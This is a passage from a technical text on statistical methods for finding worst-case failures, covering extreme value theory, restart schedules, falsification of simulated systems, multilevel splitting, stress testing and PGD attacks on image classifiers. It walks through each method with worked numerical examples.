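The counts are better at showing that a search is unfinished than at showing that it is complete. They also leave out how severe each optimum is. *Sequential stopping rules for the multistart algorithm in global optimisation* (Betrò and Schoen, 1987) instead bases its stopping rules on a statistical model of the values found.

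## How the worst value found grows with the number of runs

A tester who records how severe each result is and how often it occurs can estimate how much worse the worst result would get with more runs.

Let F(x) be the probability that a single run ends at severity x or less. The worst of n runs is at or below x only if all n runs are, so its distribution is F(x)ⁿ. If outcomes vary continuously, the next run is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 results, so it is the worst so far with probability 1/(n + 1). The worst of n runs is therefore near the severity that a single run exceeds with probability 1/n.

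Individual searches vary a lot around this level. In 90% of searches with 1,000 runs, between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 330 further runs would beat the record.

On the line of 100 inputs, the worst severity found averages 60 for one run, 80 for ten and 95 for 100. Although the average rises smoothly, the worst result in any single search jumps from 70 or less to 95 when a run starts in the right basin.

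### Outcomes that follow a bell curve

If run outcomes follow a bell curve, the expected maximum is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 runs, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. For large n, this distance grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so each tenfold increase in runs adds less than the one before. With a mean severity of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected maximum is about 82 after 1,000 runs, and another 9,000 runs raise it by only about six points.

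A tester could estimate the mean and standard deviation from a few dozen runs and use them to forecast the worst value that more runs would find. That forecast depends on whether the bell curve still holds three or four standard deviations out, and so few runs provide little evidence about that.

### Three shapes for the maximum

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, makes assumptions only about the far end of the distribution. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sets out its central theorem, which concerns the highest of n independent draws, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum settles into a fixed shape that isn't a single point, that shape is one of three.

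| Shape | Probability that the maximum is at most y | Effect of m times as many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−(y − a)/b)) | Adds b ln m to the maximum |
| Fréchet | exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−c)), for y above a | Multiplies the height above a by m^(1/c) |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−((a − y)/b)^c), for y below a | Divides the gap below the ceiling a by m^(1/c) |

The last column follows from the middle one because making m times as many runs raises the probability to the power m. For the Gumbel shape, this is the same as increasing a by b ln m.

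How much further runs raise the maximum depends strongly on which of the three shapes applies. With c = 2, a hundred times as many runs make the maximum ten times as high above a under the Fréchet shape, but close only nine tenths of the remaining gap to the upper limit under the reverse Weibull. Under the Gumbel shape, every doubling of the number of runs adds the same amount to the maximum. The bell curve belongs to the Gumbel class, although its b shrinks slowly as n grows. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for language models also use a Gumbel-type tail.

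A score with a fixed maximum rules out the Fréchet shape but not the Gumbel, because distributions in the Gumbel class can also have a ceiling. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) propose an estimator for this case. For example, if a run ends within g of the ceiling with probability e^(−1/g), the worst of n runs is about 1/ln n below the ceiling. Squaring the number of runs therefore only halves the gap, from 0.14 after 1,000 runs to 0.07 after a million.

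Restart searches fit the theorem less well than random draws do. If a share θ of runs end at the same highest peak, then with enough runs the maximum almost always equals that peak, and its distribution has no shape left to fit. The theory can still be a useful approximation when there are so many local optima that their values are nearly continuous, and the number of runs n is well below 1/θ.

### Estimating the ceiling

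Under the reverse Weibull shape, the largest values seen help estimate the ceiling. *Estimation of the minimum of a function using order statistics* (de Haan, 1980) brought this idea to optimisation, and its 1981 journal version covers uniform random draws from a space with a single optimum.

An interval for this case needs only the two highest values, M₁ and M₂. Near a smooth, rounded peak, severity falls with the square of the distance. The region within g of the ceiling therefore has a radius proportional to √g and, with d parameters, a volume proportional to g^(d/2). This is the reverse Weibull shape with c = d/2, so the tester knows c in advance. Given M₂, the best draw is equally likely to be anywhere in the region above M₂. It follows that, with 95% confidence, the ceiling is at most

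M₁ + (M₁ − M₂)/(0.95^(−2/d) − 1).

The second term is 19 times the gap between the two highest severities when there are two parameters, and 97 times the gap when there are ten. If those severities are 0.900 and 0.899, the upper limit is 0.919 for two parameters and 0.997 for ten.

*Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* gives conditions under which such intervals also work for other sampling distributions. With local search, however, c is no longer d/2, because the spread of results comes from differences in height between peaks. The tester therefore has to estimate c from the data.

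Later work in statistics deals with that problem. Hall (1982), in *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution*, uses more of the largest observations as the sample grows, which improves on estimators that use a fixed number. Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989), in *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution*, estimate a single index whose sign separates the three shapes, then use it to estimate the ceiling. Hall and Wang (1999), in *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods*, offer a method for small numbers of extremes, where maximum likelihood often gives no answer.

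These methods are designed to extrapolate beyond the data. De Haan gives the example of the Dutch sea dikes. After the flood of 1953, the government set the yearly probability that the sea rises above them at 1 in 10,000, but nobody has 10,000 years of records. Engineers have to assume that the tail they estimate from measured storms also describes a storm severe enough to overtop the dikes.

### Why restarts lose force on large problems

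Studies of the travelling salesman problem and of graph partitioning have found that the values of local optima bunch together as problems grow. Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, in *Iterated Local Search*, report that on large, typical instances the average result of a local search stays a fixed percentage above the optimum, while the results cluster more and more tightly around that average. Independent restarts therefore become less and less likely to reach the better solutions that still exist.

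They ran restarts of 3-opt, a local search that replaces up to three links of a tour at a time, for 120 seconds on each of 13 standard instances. The table shows how much longer the best tour was than the shortest possible one, averaged over ten trials. The last column is for iterated local search, which perturbs its best tour instead of starting afresh.

| Cities | Restarts in 120 seconds | Excess with restarts | Excess with iterated search |
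|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17,507 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 442 | 4,394 | 0.83% | 0.11% |
| 1,002 | 910 | 2.72% | 0.14% |
| 2,392 | 216 | 4.38% | 0.54% |
| 3,795 | 134 | 38.8% | 0.58% |
| 5,915 | 34 | 6.90% | 0.66% |

The table overstates the effect of bunching, because larger instances also got far fewer restarts. On a bell curve, the best of 17,507 runs is about 4.0 standard deviations from the mean, and the best of 34 is about 2.1. The 3,795-city result also shows that the layout of the cities can matter more than their number.

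Schreiber and Martin, in *Cut Size Statistics of Graph Bisection Heuristics*, measured the spread directly, so their evidence is cleaner. They studied the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two equal halves with as few links as possible between them, and tried several search methods on 10,000 random networks of 50 to 200 nodes. For every method, the mean and variance of the number of links between the halves both grew in proportion to the number of nodes, N. The standard deviation therefore grows like √N, and as a percentage of the mean it shrinks like 1/√N.

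Extrapolated to very large networks, their simplest local search ends 18.2% above the best method they tried, a form of simulated annealing, and the stronger Kernighan–Lin search ends 9.6% above it. They did not know the true optimum. If the spread of results keeps shrinking as networks grow, restarts become an impractical way to close a fixed percentage gap. Suppose the standard deviation is 2% of the mean at 100 nodes, and a tester wants a result 5% better than average. That is 2.5 standard deviations away, and about one run in 160 achieves it. At 400 nodes the standard deviation is half as large, so the same improvement is five standard deviations away and takes about 3.5 million runs. At 900 nodes it takes about 30 trillion. The bell curve is only approximate that far out, but the number of runs still grows roughly exponentially with the number of nodes.

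Schreiber and Martin argue that the bunching occurs because the number of cut links is a sum of many small, weakly related contributions. A failure search will have the same problem if its severity is also such a sum, for example a passenger's total discomfort over a long simulated drive. The argument doesn't apply to the closest distance to a pedestrian during the drive, because that depends on a single moment.

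Bunching can also mislead a tester about how close the search is to the worst case. Even if 1,000 runs all end within 1% of each other, they may be far from the ceiling, because searches on large networks bunch in the same way while missing much better solutions. The same may be true of the 100,000 restarts against image classifiers, whose final losses fell in a narrow range.

### A worst case outside the tail

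Extrapolation also fails when the worst case isn't part of the tail the tester has seen. Suppose again that one run in a million reaches the worst case, an isolated basin with severity 5, and that ordinary runs end at severities spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 1,000 runs, the two highest values will typically be about 0.999 and 0.998. The formula above with c = 1 then puts the ceiling at no more than 1.02, with nominal 95% confidence.

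For a while, more runs make this problem worse. After 10,000 runs, the upper limit is typically about 1.002, so the estimate looks more precise, but the chance of having found the basin is still only 1%. A goodness-of-fit test doesn't help, because the ordinary runs do follow the fitted curve. The theorem still holds, but it describes what happens as n grows without limit, and after 10,000 runs the isolated basin is still unlikely to have affected the maximum.

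### The dispute over CLEVER

Weng and colleagues used extreme value theory to score how well an image classifier resists adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. A safety guarantee needs a size below which no change can fool the classifier, whereas a successful attack shows only that a change of a certain size is enough to fool it.

A limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change gives a lower bound on the image change needed to alter its answer, in the same way that Devroye rules out a ball around each measurement. If the current answer scores g higher than another answer, and L is the fastest that this gap can change, then no change to the image smaller than g/L can make the other answer score higher. The true L is the steepest gradient of the gap anywhere near the image, so finding it is itself a worst-case search.

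Their score, CLEVER, replaces L with an estimate. For each image and each wrong answer, the method does the following:

1. Draw 1,024 random points near the image, calculate the gradient at each and keep the steepest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which takes 512,000 gradients in total.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its ceiling as L.

If the ceiling comes out too low, the score is too high and the classifier looks safer than it is.

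The fits looked excellent. For close to 100% of the images, a standard test found no significant departure from the reverse Weibull shape. But the scores also had to stay below the size of every successful attack, and some didn't. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, a known attack succeeded with a smaller change than the score allowed on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the choice of wrong answer. On two other large networks this happened on at most 4%. (These figures use straight-line distance. When Weng and colleagues measured the largest change to any one value in the image, it never happened.)

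Weng and colleagues point out that the scores exceeded the distortions the attacks needed by fairly small amounts. Still, each of these cases proves that the estimated L was too low, and a stronger attack could only reveal more of them. Nearly all the images had passed the goodness-of-fit test, so passing it did not guarantee that the ceiling was right.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample to the method. It modifies an ordinary, vulnerable classifier to round each input value to one of 255 steps. This barely changes the classifier's answers, so it stays vulnerable. But the rounding function is flat except at the jumps, so random points almost surely all have a gradient of zero, and the classifier gets a very high CLEVER score.

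The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp that covers a fraction δ of the step. The function then meets the theory's conditions and has an enormous L, but random sampling reveals the steep slope only if a point lands on a ramp. With one input value and δ = 10⁻⁸, there is about a 99.5% chance that all 512,000 points miss the ramps. The ramps correspond to the isolated basin in the previous example, and δ corresponds to the hit probability.

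Goodfellow adds that rounding in computer arithmetic can flatten gradients in similar ways, and that the method gives no warning when this happens. The general complaint is that the method estimates a bound without proving it.

This case can arise in practice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference that year relied on hiding useful gradients, and noted that a defence can do this unintentionally.

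Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in a follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that they built the score for network designers, who can see how their network processes an input. A designer who knows about the rounding step can pass the gradient through as if the step weren't there, because rounding changes the input so little. They tested this on 100 images with a network that first either cut each colour from 8 bits to 3 or compressed the image. With either change, the scores fell by 19% to 28%, so the hidden gradients no longer made the network look safer.

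This fix handles the staircase if the tester knows it's there. It doesn't address the complaint about estimated bounds, and the estimate also failed on an Inception-v3 network that had no such defence. A black-box search also can't use the fix. Weng and colleagues accept that a tester who can only compare outputs at nearby inputs would face the problem Goodfellow describes, but reply that CLEVER was never meant for that setting.

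## Dividing a budget between more restarts, longer runs and guided search

A tester with a fixed number of evaluations has to choose how many runs to make and how long each one lasts. They can also give promising runs more time, or use earlier results to decide where to search next.

### When to cut a run short

Let X be the number of steps a run needs to reach the target, with X infinite if the run never gets there. The distribution of X over all runs is called the run-time distribution. If the tester abandons every run after L steps, a run succeeds with probability P(X ≤ L) and costs min(X, L) steps. The mean number of runs until the first success is 1/P(X ≤ L), so the mean total cost is

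E[min(X, L)] / P(X ≤ L).

This is the earlier b/θ, except that b and θ now both depend on L. A higher limit raises the hit probability, but each failed run uses more of the budget.

On the line of 100 inputs, a full run measures about 11 inputs, so finding the worst peak takes about 220 measurements on average. But every run that finds this peak does so within four measurements, so abandoning each run after four keeps θ at 0.05 and cuts the average to about 80, fewer than the 100 that plain random draws need. With a limit of three, θ drops to 0.03 and the average rises to about 100.

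The limit L doesn't affect the expected total number of steps if every step has the same chance p of hitting the target, however long the run has already lasted. Then P(X ≤ L) = 1 − (1 − p)^L and E[min(X, L)] = [1 − (1 − p)^L]/p, so the expected total, E[min(X, L)]/P(X ≤ L), is 1/p for every L. Such run times are called geometric, or exponential when time is continuous. Hoos and Stützle found run times close to exponential on some hard problems, according to *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms*.

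Restarts help when run times have a heavy tail, meaning that a few runs take extremely long. Suppose that the number of steps X a run needs to succeed satisfies P(X > x) = 100/(100 + x). Half of all runs then succeed within 100 steps, but the mean is infinite. Restarting every 100 steps reduces the mean total to 139 steps. Restarting every 1,000 steps gives 264, and every 10,000 steps gives 466, so even a limit that is far too high greatly reduces the mean.

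This example belongs to a family of run-time distributions that Lorenz (2017) analyses in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, with P(X > x) = (1 + kx/σ)^(−1/k) for run time X. Restarts reduce the mean run time if k is positive, have no effect if k = 0 (the exponential case), and increase it if k is negative, for instance when run times are spread evenly up to a maximum. As a quick test, Lorenz notes that restarting at the median helps if the median run time is less than half the mean. Half of the runs succeed by then, so the mean total run time is at most twice the median.

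The gain from restarting can be too small to matter. If the natural logarithm of the run time follows a bell curve, which is common for local search, restarting after some time limit always lowers the mean run time, but Lorenz finds the improvement marginal until the standard deviation of that logarithm exceeds about 0.8. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) reports a larger gain for small neural networks trained on medical data. Restarting after 418 passes through the data cut the mean training time by 40%, to 547 passes.

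### A schedule for an unknown distribution

A tester facing a new system doesn't know the run-time distribution and so can't calculate the best limit. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) proposed a list of run lengths that works reasonably well for any distribution:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The list grows by repeating everything in it so far and then adding the next power of two. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight steps. The schedule keeps dividing the time equally as it adds longer runs. One of the lengths is always within a factor of two of the best limit. That length's share of the time shrinks only as the number of different lengths increases, and this number grows like the logarithm of the total time.

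"Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms" (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) gives a restart schedule that can be used without knowing the distribution of run times. If restarting at the best fixed limit takes ℓ steps on average, this schedule takes on average at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. The paper also proves that no other schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

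The schedule can still be much worse than never restarting, as *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out. Suppose that every run hits the target at exactly step 1,000. A single run would need only those 1,000 steps, but the schedule spends 10,240 steps on shorter runs before it allows one to last 1,024 steps, so it needs 11,240 in all. The guarantee also depends on time having a smallest unit, which the tester has to choose.

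A random version gives each run t steps with probability 6/(π²t²), which again divides the expected time about equally among short, medium and long runs. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies restart schedules to programs that plan a robot's movements.

### Restarting a language model's search

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, tested Luby's schedule on searches run by a language model. In each iteration, the model writes a short program to control a steel rolling mill and a simulator scores it. The model then uses the feedback to write the next program. They ran 52 independent searches, totalling 730 iterations, and recorded when each search first reached a given score.

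They used these times to calculate the expected number of iterations under each fixed limit, with the formula above, and to simulate 20,000 sequences of runs under Luby's schedule. The table shows the mean number of iterations needed to reach each score. The unit is the length of the shortest run.

| Score to reach | Best fixed limit | Cost with that limit | Restart every 30 | Luby, unit 1 | Luby, unit 5 |
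|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 35 | 17 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 21 | 20.2 | 33.7 | 45.1 | 36.2 |
| 45 | 24 | 40.5 | 61.0 | 101.2 | 68.9 |
| 50 | 19 | 76.0 | 140.0 | 214.1 | 110.8 |

With a unit of five iterations, the schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best fixed limit. With a unit of one, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because most of the budget goes to runs that are too short. The best limits lie between 12 and 24 iterations, but runs of one, two, four and eight iterations together use two thirds of the first 192 iterations. Siboni and colleagues incorrectly attribute the result to one-iteration runs, which they write take up most of the budget. Those runs make up half of all runs but use only a sixth of the first 192 iterations.

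The comparison is somewhat unfair to the schedule because Siboni and colleagues picked the best limits in hindsight from the same 52 searches. The last row is also uncertain because at most a quarter of 19-iteration runs reached a score of 50.

They also actually ran the schedule, with a unit of five, for 15 runs totalling 160 iterations. The best program scored 51.6, against 55.5 for the best of the original 52 searches. In 14 of the 15 runs, a later program beat the first one the model wrote, so a search that only sampled fresh programs would have lost most of the benefit of refinement. The exception was a run whose first working program scored 50.0.

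In another 15 runs, later runs were given the three best programs found so far. The median result rose from 34.4 to 43.2, but the best fell from 51.6 to 48.3. One trial of each kind is too little to be conclusive, but sharing information could well make runs more alike, which would improve the typical run without improving the most extreme one, the result that matters to a tester looking for a rare worst case.

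### Giving more time to promising runs

Luby's schedule fixes every run's length in advance, regardless of how well the run is doing. Bet-and-run instead starts with several short trials, then spends the rest of the budget continuing the best one. In experiments on the travelling salesman problem and a problem about covering networks, the best version ran 40 trials with 1% of the budget each and spent the remaining 60% continuing the best trial (Lissovoi, Sudholt and colleagues, 2017, *Theoretical results on bet-and-run as an initialisation strategy*).

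The trials have to last long enough to show which run has potential. Lissovoi and colleagues prove this on a landscape of n switches, where the score is 3n/4 if at most half the switches are on, and otherwise equals the number that are on. Consider a search that flips one random switch at a time and keeps the change unless the score drops. It can reach the maximum from a state with more than half the switches on, but once at most half are on, it can never get back above half.

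With 100 switches, a start on the slope typically scores a little over 50, while any start on the plateau scores 75. A tester who compares ten starts immediately will therefore pick one on the plateau more than 99.9% of the time, and the search will then never find the maximum. A single random start would have almost an even chance of finding it. A run on the slope needs about 70 steps to overtake the plateau, so the tester will probably choose correctly if the trials last well beyond that. In a failure search, the plateau could be a mild fault that is easy to reach but never gets worse.

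Other methods keep many runs open and choose which to advance in each round. In *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms*, György and Kocsis assume that a run's remaining improvement after n steps is at most c × g(n), where the tester knows the shape g but not the constant c. Their method advances each run that would have the highest potential for some range of c.

For example, let g(n) = 1/n. A run at severity 0.80 after 100 steps could reach 0.80 + c/100, and a run at 0.70 after 10 steps could reach 0.70 + c/10. The first run has more potential if c is below about 1.1, and the second has more if c is above that, so both get another step. A third run, at 0.65 after 50 steps, has less potential than the second for every c, so it gets no step this round.

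György and Kocsis prove that, in the long run, their allocation rule needs at most quadratically more evaluations to match a local search that starts in the best basin. If that local search needs 1,000 evaluations, the bound is on the order of a million. In their experiments the increase was only logarithmic. Their rule also doesn't assume, as earlier methods did, that run results follow an extreme value distribution. But no allocation rule helps until some run has started in the right basin, which takes 1/θ random starts on average.

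### Moving on from a local optimum

Researchers disagree about whether iterated local search, which perturbs a local optimum and climbs again, is better than restarting from a random point. Aleti, Wallace and Wagner (2019), in *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?*, tested it on 14,000 artificial landscapes. Perturbing the current solution was ineffective, even with large changes, when neighbouring solutions tended to have similar scores. The three researchers argue that most practical problems, including the travelling salesman problem, have this property, and they recommend random restarts as the default.

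That recommendation doesn't fit the travelling salesman results of Lourenço and colleagues, in which iterated search came much closer than restarts to the shortest tour on large instances. A likely explanation is that similarity between neighbours is a poor guide to whether good local optima lie near each other. If they do, in a pattern called a big valley, a changed copy of a good solution is a much better start than a random one, but fresh starts are better for finding a worst case far from the other optima.

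Simulated annealing can leave a poor basin without restarting because it sometimes accepts moves that make the result worse, though less often as the search goes on. Jacobson and Yücesan (2004), in *Analyzing the Performance of Generalized Hill Climbing Algorithms*, show that a quantity based on the basins of attraction determines whether annealing or random restarts are better at reaching the global optimum.

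If one annealing search uses as many evaluations as m restarts, annealing is better when its chance of reaching the target exceeds 1 − (1 − θ)^m. With θ = 0.01 and m = 100, it has to succeed more than 63% of the time. On the earlier landscape of 20 switches, where severity rises towards all-on but the worst case is all-off, annealing would nearly always drift to all-on, while restarts would hit the worst case about once in 50,000 runs. A tester usually can't check beforehand whether annealing will do better, because that depends on basins they can't see.

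In *Some Remarks on the Optimal Level of Randomization in Global Optimization*, Theodosopoulos studies a search that at each step either moves downhill, with a fixed probability p, or jumps to a random point. If the valleys that don't lead to the target are deep enough, the best value of p does better than jumping only after reaching a local minimum, because the search wastes less time descending into those valleys. But if p is too low, jumps interrupt too many descents toward the target. With p = 0.9 and a target ten moves away, only 35% of descents reach it without an interruption.

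### Counting simulations until the first failure

Guided search suits simulators of cars, aircraft and industrial machines because each simulation can return a graded measure of how close the system came to failing, which engineers call robustness. For a rule that a car's speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. A negative value means the search has found a failure.

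The annual ARCH-COMP competition, which began in 2017, includes a category for tools that search for such failures. Its results show how often each tool finds a failure and how many simulations it needs on average. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) also plots the share of searches still unsuccessful after each number of simulations, which gives the whole run-time distribution.

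A tester should combine the two competition figures, the success rate and the average number of simulations in successful searches, before comparing tools. Suppose a tool finds a failure in seven of ten searches, after 600 simulations on average, and gives up after 1,500 in the other three. The formula for restarts gives (7 × 600 + 3 × 1,500)/7, or about 1,240 simulations per failure found, which is about twice the 600 average for successful searches. Ten searches are also a small sample, since a tool with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time.

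A fast tool can miss failures that a slower one finds. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reviews 2024 results in which the tool FReaK needed very few simulations but missed failures in two benchmark problems where DTFal, a generally slower tool, succeeded. Simulation counts can also leave out training. Corso and colleagues report that the most successful tool in 2019 needed only one simulation on some problems after training.

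Knowledge about the system can reduce the number of simulations even more than a better optimiser can. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) used a language model to choose the inputs. The model receives the names of the inputs and outputs, the results so far, and the moment at which the system came closest to failing. Their method needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 specifications, and on six it typically found a failure in the first simulation.

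The speed rule shows how that is possible. An input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings over 50 seconds. In the first 20 seconds, full throttle without braking reaches 120.2 and breaks the rule, while releasing the throttle after the third setting reaches only 119.6. Four throttle and two brake settings affect this period. If each had to fall in the most extreme 5% of its range, about one random draw in 64 million would succeed. A language model can propose full throttle on its first attempt because its training covers what "throttle" means. This advantage will be smaller for failures that the input names don't suggest.

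### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and measure the severity of each.
2. Set a level that the worst tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again, then try 1,000 small random moves on each copy, rejecting any that fall below the level.
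4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the failure threshold.

Multiplying the shares kept in each round by the share of failures in the final round gives an estimate of how often inputs from the original distribution fail. If seven rounds each keep a tenth and 40% of the inputs in the next round are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.4, or 4 in 100 million.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Random sampling missed eight of these even with ten billion samples per property, but splitting found a counterexample for all 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

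The number of evaluations splitting needs grows with the logarithm of the rarity. Each round tries 10 million moves, so reaching a failure probability of 1 in 100 million takes about eight rounds, or 80 million evaluations. Random sampling would need 100 million on average to find its first failure, which is not much more. At a failure probability of 1 in a trillion, splitting takes about 120 million evaluations, while random sampling takes a trillion on average.

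This works only if rising severity leads to the failure. On the landscape of 20 switches, the surviving inputs would gather where most switches are on, so the method would miss the worst case at all-off unless the first 10,000 draws included it, which has about a 1% chance. Webb and colleagues also stop the search and report zero when the estimated probability falls below a chosen minimum. They acknowledge that the method can therefore miss failures in very small regions, which matters if an adversary is looking for them.

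### Learning from weaker agents

Splitting needs a graded measure of severity, but some failures are all or nothing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a simulated car either hits a wall or doesn't, and a simulated humanoid either falls or stays up. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had used just under 300,000 episodes, and that many random test episodes would still have about a 6.5% chance of showing no fall.

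Failures this rare provide almost no examples for training a network, so Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on episodes from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. To test the final agent, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Running the predictor takes very little compute compared with a simulation.

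| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes per failure found | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided episodes per failure found | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to a failure, random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to a failure, guided | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Speedup including predictor training | 27 times | 61 times |

The episode counts are medians over five agents. The last row is the fairest comparison for a tester who wants a single failure. A tester who needs many failures only has to train the predictor once, so they get closer to the larger ratios.

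The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient when the new failures look nothing like the old ones. They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but one agent had learned to handle all of those conditions while still failing on others, so a tester who used replay alone would have concluded that it was safe.

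### Looking for the most likely failure

A simulation can always produce a crash by having another car swerve into the lane at the last moment, but engineers learn very little from a crash that no driver could avoid. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable chain of events that ends in a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use reinforcement learning to choose disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. The reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so ten disturbances with a probability of one half each (1 in 1,024 together) score higher than a single one-in-a-million swerve.

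Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Much of the simulator's internal state is hidden, so the search chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generators and builds a tree of the outcomes. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. To compare ACAS X with its predecessor, Lee and colleagues used another version that runs both systems side by side and looks for paths on which only ACAS X fails.

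The failure frequency depends on the total probability of all failure paths, not just the most likely one. A thousand different paths with a probability of one in a million each contribute more to it than one path with a probability of one in 100,000, but the search would report the single path.

### When guidance beats random search

In a world-model study published in August 2026, Shi and colleagues compared guided and blind search on equal budgets. They ran 64 searches of 64 queries with each of three methods. On the large grid described earlier, random search passed the failure threshold in 10.9% of searches, a standard guided method in 40.6%, and BasinLens, their own method, in 54.7%. The standard guided method fits a statistical surface to the results so far, then queries the input with the highest sum of predicted severity and a multiple of the uncertainty. BasinLens also tries changing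 one named part of the worst inputs found so far, such as the agent's starting position.

At its observed rate, random search would need about 290 queries to match the standard guided method and 440 to match BasinLens. Guidance therefore had the same effect as increasing the budget roughly fivefold to sevenfold, though the random-search baseline rests on only seven successful searches. BasinLens's advantage over random search is almost certainly not due to chance, but its advantage over the standard guided method could be (p = 0.061).

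Guided search did not always beat random search. On a smaller grid of combined settings, random search found an input among the worst 5% in 82.8% of searches with 32 queries, compared with 80.3% for the standard version of BasinLens. Two BasinLens variants designed for such combinations reached 96%. In four studies of world models for Atari games, either random search or the standard guided method did best. Shi and colleagues suggest that their method helps most when an input has several distinct parts that interact, but they changed the model and the task together, so they can't be sure of the reason.

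### The price of guidance

Guided queries aren't independent, so (1 − θ)ⁿ doesn't apply to them. If 3,000 random inputs produce no failure, the rule of three limits the failing share of the distribution to about 0.1%. The same number of guided queries gives no such limit, because they may all have fallen in one unpromising region. Increasing the budget won't reveal failures in a region that the guide never samples.

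The formula applies again if we repeat the whole guided search from independent starts, with θ now the chance that one complete search succeeds. At BasinLens's success rate of 54.7%, four independent searches would all miss only about 4% of the time. They would take 256 queries in total, while random search needs about 1,650 for a 5% miss probability. But if every guided search finds nothing, that puts an upper bound only on the guided search's success rate, not on the share of inputs that fail.

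Keeping some runs random preserves that second limit. If a tester makes half of the 3,000 queries at random, without regard to the guided results, and finds no failures, the failing share is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The random half also protects against a bad guide. Uesato and colleagues note that running random sampling alongside their method makes it at most twice as slow as random sampling alone. If only a tenth of the budget is random, the search can be up to ten times as slow, and the limit on the failing share rises to about 1%.

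## What many restarts have shown about image classifiers

A tester who can see inside a neural network can use its gradient, which is a better guide than the results of earlier queries. The gradient shows how to change every part of the input at once to make the output worse. Researchers have run gradient searches against image classifiers from as many as 100,000 starting points per image, which gives unusually good evidence of what restarts find and miss.

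### Projected gradient descent

The standard test is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack classifiers and to train them. It searches the region of images that differ from a given image by at most ε in any pixel. The severity is the classifier's loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A run goes like this:

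1. Start from a random point in the region.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives its slope with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has left the region, move it back to the edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check whether the classifier gives a wrong label.

(The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, so the attack climbs.)

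PGD uses the network's internals, so it is not a black-box search. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and PGD gets the slope for every pixel from one forward and one backward pass through the network. A tester who sees only the outputs would need 785 queries to measure the same slopes one pixel at a time. Because a black-box search gets less information from each query, it may need more restarts than PGD to search the same region.

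Researchers report the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. An image counts as misclassified if any run fools the classifier. In these papers, "20 restarts" means 20 runs in total. If a run on image i succeeds with probability θᵢ, the expected accuracy after n runs is the average of (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ over the images, with θᵢ = 1 for images the classifier mislabels even without an attack. This is the average miss probability M(n) again, with a separate θ for each image.

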